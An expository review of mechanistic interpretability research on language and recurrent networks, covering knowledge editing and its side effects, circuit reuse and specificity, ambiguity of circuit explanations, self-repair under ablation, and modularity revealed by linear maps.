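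Some recent results are more favorable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare averages for groups of layers, as Meng and colleagues had done, so they don't contradict the result for single facts. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) got a reliability score of 95.22 in Gemma3 by editing the traced layers and 94.77 by always editing the last three. Researchers still use tracing as a rough guide. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

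### What edits do to the rest of the model

As more facts in a model are edited, damage to its other abilities builds up, which would not happen if the facts sat in separate compartments. *ManiEdit* (2026) applied edits one after another to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on judging sentiment, grammar and paraphrases. After 100 edits with either of two existing methods, accuracy on all three tasks was near zero, and a third method reached the same point by 500. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT, the successor to ROME for many facts, or with a newer method called AlphaEdit, substantially lowered scores in mathematics, sentiment and inference. Both papers promote a rival method, so their comparisons may be biased against the older ones. But *MedKIT* (2026), a benchmark of medical knowledge, also found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturbed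 related facts and general abilities. Methods that look facts up in an external store did almost no such damage, as expected, since they don't change the weights.

One possible reason is that a single ROME edit also shifts the outputs for other keys slightly, by the factor s in its formula. If each edit shifts some unrelated output by 1% of its length, 100 edits shift it by about 10% in total when their directions are random, and by 100% when they all push the same way. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's activations vary much less along some directions than along others. A shift of 0.1 is negligible along a direction where activations usually vary by 10, but it is twice the usual variation along one where they vary by 0.05.

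Edits can also stop working after the model is fine-tuned. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. This was the largest drop in the study. In GPT-2 XL, however, fine-tuning on unrelated data made some failed MEMIT edits succeed, and the success rate rose by 3.37 points.

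*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) calls ROME and MEMIT strong evidence that local changes can edit at least some knowledge. That is a fair reading of the results for single edits, but they don't show that the model had stored the fact at the edited location, or that nothing else is stored there.

### Circuits for six tasks

The same questions apply to whole tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, easy and hard science exam questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model must complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3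 families.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani ranked the parts of the model by importance, which they estimated from gradients using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the Cᵢ. They looked for circuits once among whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), of which the models have 234 to 1,188, and once among the 229,000 to 350,000 individual neurons in the MLP blocks. They then measured three properties.

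**Reuse** is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in S, reuse is 87.5%.

**Necessity** compares ablating S with ablating a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, taken from outside S:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

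**The specificity gap** for task A is the damage from ablating A's own circuit minus the average damage to A from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks:

gap = Δ_A(S_A) − average of Δ_A(S_B)

If removing addition's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. Both figures measure damage to the same task, so a gap can't arise merely because one task is more fragile than another, which is the usual problem with a single lesion.

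| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are specific, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. These results came from setting the ablated parts to zero. When Li and Subramani used average activations instead, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

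Researchers have sometimes treated overlap between two tasks' circuits as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium the circuit for IOI shared 78% of its attention heads with one for naming the colours of objects. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. Overlap alone may therefore show only that both tasks need the same general machinery.

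The component-level result is less surprising given how much of the model each circuit contains. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuit for each example has 24 components. For addition under EAP-IG, an average of 23.7 of those components are MLP blocks. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Ablating either circuit removes nearly every MLP block in the model, which would probably disrupt any task.

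This also weakens the necessity scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit under EAP-IG contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a random set from outside the circuit can't have the same mix of components. Necessity may be high partly because a transformer doesn't work without its MLP blocks. The gap of 0.7 points is therefore weak evidence against modularity in general. It mostly shows that an MLP block is too large a unit to be a module for one task.

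In the two Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain many more attention heads than EAP-IG's, and the specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. But in the Llama and Qwen models, the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points, so including more heads doesn't always make a circuit specific.

Li and Subramani also took the components that appear in every example's circuit for a task, excluded those that a second task's circuit also contains, and ablated the rest. For most tasks, the ablation hurt other tasks as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% of theirs. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition calculation in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, so addition may be more modular than most tasks.

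**Why so few neurons recur.** On IOI, the components that determine the answer seem to differ between examples, which could explain the low reuse without neuron-level circuits being mostly noise. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders in place of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which reduces its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. The recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary. If so, a circuit defined as the parts common to most examples leaves out the parts that determine the answer.

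Features were otherwise much like neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and their specificity was about the same. These results took only about a tenth as many features as neurons.

**Disagreement between methods.** The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks accounts for some of this, but the two methods also ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36. At least one method may misidentify which components matter. A network may also contain several circuits for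 the same task, with each method finding a different one.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the second possibility on networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to describe its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

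A second XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations between them, shows where such numbers come from. One circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer and one output neuron. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 of its interpretations, which are few enough to count by hand.

In the first hidden layer, one neuron has to represent "not both inputs are 1" and the other "neither input is 1". Either neuron can represent either condition, depending on the threshold chosen between off and on, so there are 2 possibilities.

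The second hidden layer has the same ambiguity. Its first neuron's activation is lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0 and highest when both are 1. The neuron is on when the inputs are equal if the threshold is 0.151, but only when both are 1 if the threshold is 0.397. The second neuron can likewise stand for "not both" or for "the inputs differ". Three of the four combinations allow the output neuron to compute XOR. The fourth, "both" with "not both", fails because neither separates (0, 0) from (0, 1).

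Each of these three combinations allows 4 choices of gates. A gate with two inputs needs a rule for four cases, but some cases never arise. "Neither" is never true while "not both" is false, so two gates that differ only in that case fit the network equally well. The total is

2 × 3 × 4 = 24

The factor of 4 is harmless, because those interpretations assign every neuron the same behavior on every input the network receives. That leaves six accounts that conflict, because they differ on which inputs a neuron treats alike. The ambiguity is still real, but much smaller than a reader would expect from the headline numbers.

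Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. The test here is stricter. When they patch a neuron's activation from one run into another, the output has to change exactly as it would if one copied the corresponding step of the algorithm. In this network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed. The two simplest were

(A or B) and not (A and B)

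not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

These are the same calculation with the intermediate results negated, and the other two formulas add a redundant step to it. So the stricter test came close to identifying one algorithm, but it didn't identify one place, because two of the three neurons in the first hidden layer can stand for "A or B" and the formula works with either. In the main example, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto neurons, with perfect mappings for both.

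The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. Every network had more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity. Language models do far more than four things, so this effect could matter a great deal for them, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check. In the study's largest network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

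### Necessary but not exclusive

None of these results shows that the parts researchers find are irrelevant. A shared part can be a module in the ordinary sense. Many programs call the same sorting routine, and deleting it would break all of them, but the routine still has a definite function. Li and Subramani suggest that models may likewise learn general operations and use them for many tasks, which could help them generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was. The specificity gap would count against such components even if researchers understood them perfectly.

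A unique explanation is also unnecessary for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can judge an explanation by whether it predicts and controls behaviour. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the formulations match on every experiment, while two circuits that match on the tests so far may differ on the next one. For example, in the small XOR network, one could swap the ambiguous neuron's activation between a run on (0, 0) and a run on (1, 1). The swap should make no difference if the neuron stands for "the inputs are equal", but it may change the output if the neuron stands for "both are 1".

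How much specificity matters depends on the researcher's goal. Predicting that a model will fail when some component breaks only requires knowing that the component is necessary. Removing a dangerous ability while keeping the rest requires finding a part that other abilities don't use, and ablating whole heads and MLP blocks rarely identifies one. Ablation can also understate a part's role, because later layers may compensate for the loss. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space, which can change part of a component's output and leave the rest in place.

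## Removing a part and watching others compensate

Ablation, like a lesion study, assumes that removing one part leaves the others working as before. Brains violate this assumption over time, as in the zebra finches that recovered their song. In a language model, later components often make up for much of the loss within a single pass, even though the weights stay fixed.

### Direct and total effects

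A component's direct effect on a token is what its output adds to that token's logit. Researchers calculate it as the dot product of the output with the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, holding the last normalisation at its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the component and recompute everything after it.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower the logit by 3. If later heads respond by adding 2, the logit falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

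self-repair = −1 − (−3) = 2

At least two kinds of network could produce these numbers. In the table, head B comes after head A.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Backup, A ablated | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Opposition, intact | 3 | −2 | 7 | 8 |
| Opposition, A ablated | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In one network, a backup starts to contribute when A fails, so the measured loss of 1 understates what A does in the intact model. In the other, an opposing head subtracts part of what A writes, so A's net contribution was only 1 even before it was removed. Someone who sees only the logit can't tell the two networks apart.

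### Name movers and their backups

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the circuit that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, uses for indirect object identification (IOI), for instance to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit in 2022. Its main heads are:

- duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect that "John" has already appeared
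- S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which carry this information to the last position and steer attention away from "John"
- three name movers, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit
- two negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" and lower its logit

The usual measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight other heads, the backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run during the same ablation lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response causes part of the repair.

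Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find backups. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much its ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the backups weren't responding to damage in general, they also ablated 16 other sets of three heads that hurt the task about as much. Using those sets in place of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

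Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups need no special emergency function. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes move names even when the model is intact. They also start doing so on the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Perhaps each layer improves the draft answer in the stream where it still can. If the name movers failed, the signal that a name is needed would remain in the stream, and a later head would act on it. This can't be true of all heads, since induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

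### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

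In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating the attention heads of layer 18 in a Chinchilla model made those of layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. Most other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused such backups, but this model was trained without it.

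McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks often lowered the logit of the predicted token, but lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. After ablations in the middle layers, this change and the stronger response of later attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention layers accounted for more of the recovery after early ablations. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the recovery came from the MLP blocks lowering the logit less.

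### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text and several model families. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Some repair occurred even for heads with no attention or MLP block after them. The only remaining step was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream. S then shrinks to S′, and whatever is left in the stream counts for more:

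Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda give this figure only as a rough indication. Elsewhere they say that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect, for example, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

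Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons in late MLP blocks. Typically, such a neuron lowers the correct logit in the intact model and lowers it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last block repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda don't give the total share of repair from these neurons, because many others shift slightly in both directions and partly cancel out. Which neurons contribute most also varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

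### Varying the dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated part were already working against it in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. Deleting the part can't test this because it compares just two states. If one weakens the part gradually, another part that switches on to compensate should do nothing at first and then jump, while one that was already opposing it should respond in proportion.

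Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, says nothing about which statement the model is reading. For the true statement, a dose λ sets the activation to

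4 + 2λ

For the true statement, a dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its original value for the false statement. For the false statement, the neuron's value is 4 − 2λ, so changing the dose shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

To measure what a later neuron contributes at some dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, at that statement's mirrored dose. The contribution E is the amount by which this reduces the model's margin for the correct verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, it was roughly a straight line:

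E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the neuron's fixed sensitivity to the core's signal. A counterweight is a neuron with a negative γ, and a relay is a neuron with a positive γ.

For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. On the line, its contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. A researcher who ablated the core by setting it to the midpoint would count the 1.16 increase as repair, although the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict.

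Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, mostly neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The size of γ also correlated with how well a unit's input weights matched the core's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). One can calculate this match without running the model.

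They then varied the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten IOI circuit heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backups, and the steepest slope among them was −0.127. A negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10, had by far the steepest slope overall, at −0.886. Two other backups did not respond measurably. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became straight when they also varied the dose of head 7.

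### Evidence for release and for backup

The straight lines are weaker evidence against switching than they seem, because the mirrored doses can hide a threshold. A later neuron might output the amount by which the core exceeds 4, and zero otherwise. At a dose of 1, the core is at 6 for one statement and 2 for the other, so the neuron's outputs differ by 2. At a dose of ½, the core is at 5 and 3, and the difference is 1. The difference is 0 at a dose of 0, and −2 at a dose of −1. These differences lie exactly on a straight line, even though the neuron is off for at least one of the two statements at every dose.

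The slopes for GPT-2 small don't have this problem, because their comparison value came from the intact model. But they are averages over 300 pairs of prompts, so a head's average could rise steadily even if the head switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fits the additional doses better than a line, and that their results don't rule out parts that become active only under ablation.

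A head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 at the midpoint, just like the backup in the first table. The IOI backups seem closer to this case than to the neuron in Qwen. Gong and colleagues measured their direct effect at +0.57 before any ablation, so together they already favoured "Mary", and ablation made them favour it more. (The two studies measure contributions differently, so their numbers aren't comparable.) These heads may well have a standing sensitivity to the name movers, but as a group they don't oppose the answer.

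To separate release from backup, researchers can check each part's contribution in the intact model and then freeze the two kinds of part separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did this on IOI prompts in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and tracked copy-suppression heads, which, like negative name movers, lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and the responses of all other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 is a net figure and includes MLP blocks, so it may contain other kinds of released opposition.

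The next table gives results from three sizes of Pythia. The backups here are the heads that responded most to the ablation, excluding copy-suppression heads. A negative loss means the margin improved.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and copy suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
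| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair disappeared only when the researchers froze the copy-suppression heads too. In the two larger models, freezing the backups made more difference. This is consistent with the intact models, where copy suppression reduced the margin by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Both readings are therefore right about part of the repair, in proportions that depend on the model.

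Another test supports the distinction. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads responded, but the backups hardly did. The loss must therefore affect the backups indirectly, through changes in other components.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling (replacing the component's output with its output on another input) are different interventions on the dose scale. The example here again uses the core neuron with activations of 6 and 2, together with a later counterweight with γ = −1. The table shows what happens when the model reads the true statement.

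| Replacement | New activation | Dose | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Mean of true and false statements | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled from a true statement | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The same counterweight seems to repair anything from 0 to 3 units, depending on the replacement value. Zero is the most misleading choice here because it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than a false statement would. The true figure would probably be below 3, since most responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Resampling gives the same average as the mean in this example, but it takes many draws because each one either changes nothing or swaps the signal completely.

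Replacing a component with its mean isn't neutral for every prompt either. Mean ablation gave a median dose close to 0 for both name movers that Ahmad and colleagues varied. But for one of them, the dose was outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, and for the other, 8%.

The replacement also affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Zero ablation lowered the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. They advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalisation as another way to limit the distortion.

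### What a measured loss establishes

If performance on a behaviour drops sharply when a part is ablated, that is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the part, provided that the drop doesn't come from an unnatural replacement value. Other behaviours may depend on the part too. A small drop is much harder to interpret, because the part may do little, or it may have a large effect that other parts counteract or replace. The same problem affects double dissociation tests, where a function may appear spared only because later components restored it.

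Researchers can often find circuits even when compensation hides part of a component's effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so underestimating those effects by a sizeable fraction rarely changes which components stand out. The errors are more serious for borderline components and for tasks where other components compensate almost completely.

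Predicting the effect of removing heads takes a more complete circuit than explaining the intact model. Gong and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with only a circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the change in the margin with the change the same removal caused in the full model. A circuit without the backup heads was off by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads whose importance had grown most after the removal reduced the error to 0.24.

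## Modules that single neurons do not show

Engineers build microprocessors from modules. The MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, has separate circuits for storing numbers, adding them and decoding instructions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of this chip to compare the results with its known design.

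They removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, though a neuroscientist might call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, and we can learn little about what they do from which ones a game needs to start. Recordings were also misleading, because the activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen although they had no direct role in setting it.

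The chip's modules are groups of transistors, and their functions are operations such as adding two numbers. In the lesion experiment, the candidate modules were single transistors and the candidate functions were whole games, so the experiment missed the chip's modular design. Studying many transistors together did not necessarily help. Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but the analysis revealed little about how the chip computes.

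### When neurons mix functions

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables or takes part in several tasks. Most neurons in a network can be like this even if its functions are separate. Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂, that function A uses only

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

and that function B uses only

v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

The table shows what different ablations do when the activations are 3 and 1.

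| Intervention | New activations | u (function A) | v (function B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Remove the u axis | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Remove the v axis | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron disrupts both functions, but removing each rotated axis disrupts a different function and leaves the other unchanged, which is a perfect double dissociation.

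A rotation works here because the two functions use directions at right angles. If A instead used h₁ and B used 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, no rotation would separate them, but a general linear map would, by taking these two quantities as coordinates. With activations (1, 1), the coordinates are 1 and 1.4. Setting the first to zero and keeping the second at 1.4 gives the activations (0, 1.75). B is unaffected only because the intervention also raised h₂ from 1 to 1.75, so the intervention did more than remove A's input.

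*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three levels of modularity. A network has unit-level modularity if different functions use different neurons, orthogonal modularity if a rotation separates the functions, and linear modularity if an invertible linear map does. Unit-level modularity implies orthogonal modularity, which implies linear modularity.

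### Separate tasks in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They compared networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, with networks that use tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Both kinds got more than 95% of trials right on every task. Earlier researchers had found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

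The main comparison is between two tasks with no computation in common. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two stimuli is stronger. In softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with only 30% in tanh networks.

For each level, Saha and colleagues trained a map that splits the network's state into three parts: one for task 1, one for task 2 and a remainder. The training objective was that a linear readout of each task's part should give the right answer for that task. They then set one part to zero at every time step, mapped the state back, let the network continue, and measured its accuracy on new trials. Their double dissociation index (DDI) is

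DDI = min(own₁, own₂) − max(other₁, other₂)

or zero if this is negative. Here own₁ is the drop in accuracy on task 1 after ablating the part for task 1, and other₁ is the drop on task 1 after ablating the part for task 2.

| Parts made of | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

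The softplus networks are modular at every level. The tanh networks look entirely non-modular when one ablates neurons, and a trained search for a better grouping of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotations and linear maps then reveal a clear separation. (Every rotation is also a linear map, so the slightly lower softplus figure in the last row must come from the search, which doesn't optimise the index directly.)

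The values are better than they look, because the index can't reach 1 on these tasks. A random direction counts as correct 20% of the time. If ablation reduced a network to guessing, even a perfect dissociation would score only 0.75 to 0.8.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to judge. The table shows their average accuracy.

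| Ablated part | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index can't exceed about 0.37. Only the general linear map worked here, while neurons and rotations both gave values close to zero. The last row of the table shows that both tasks also depend on the remainder, so the networks aren't simply two modules side by side.

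A probe can find a direction that predicts a variable well but has little effect on accuracy. In the same networks, a regression found one direction that predicted the motion evidence with an R² of 0.77 and another that did about as well for colour, but ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index kept rising until the motion and colour parts had about 15 to 20 dimensions each.

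### Could the search find modules anywhere?

If two functions each depend on one weighted sum of the activations, some invertible linear map will separate them unless the sums are proportional. Finding such a map in this case would therefore show very little.

The method also works in recurrent networks, which are a harder test because each ablation changes the state that the network feeds back into itself, so side effects can accumulate over time. The search doesn't find separate parts for every pair of tasks. When the two tasks were the same comparison of two stimuli, with a delay added in one, the best index for any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. It was equally low when the second task added a cue about which stimuli to attend to. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled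 answers scored 0.01. The method seems to find separate parts only for tasks that the network computes separately.

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate under ablation in these models, but they tested this by retrieval instead. For vision, they combined 100 photographs with 100 painting styles, then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in a "style" subspace and a "content" subspace. The first two columns below show how much more often neighbours shared a property in the subspace meant for it than in the other subspace. The language test used sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical template. Its score is 0 if both subspaces find the right match equally often and 1 if only the intended subspace finds it.

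| Map | Style (Swin-Base) | Content (Swin-Base) | Syntax (GPT-2 XL) | Meaning (GPT-2 XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouped neurons | 1.1× | 1.0× | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2× | 2.6× | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General linear map | 16.1× | 5.3× | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family did not. The subspaces also predicted brain scans in a plausible pattern, with style doing better in early visual areas and content in higher ones.

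Like a probe, retrieval shows what information the two subspaces contain, but not whether the model uses them for different purposes. The controls don't settle this either. The separation disappeared when the labels were shuffled, so the search isn't just fitting noise. The search also failed to separate an image's content from its category, but no method could, because the content determines the category. A better control would use two properties that are both easy to read but that the model processes with the same machinery. The overlapping tasks in the recurrent networks come close to this, but there is no equivalent for the vision and language models. Saha and colleagues point out that the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

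### Training a network to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network whose neurons are themselves good units, instead of searching for a good set of directions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

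They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with all the others fixed at their average activations. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same prediction loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

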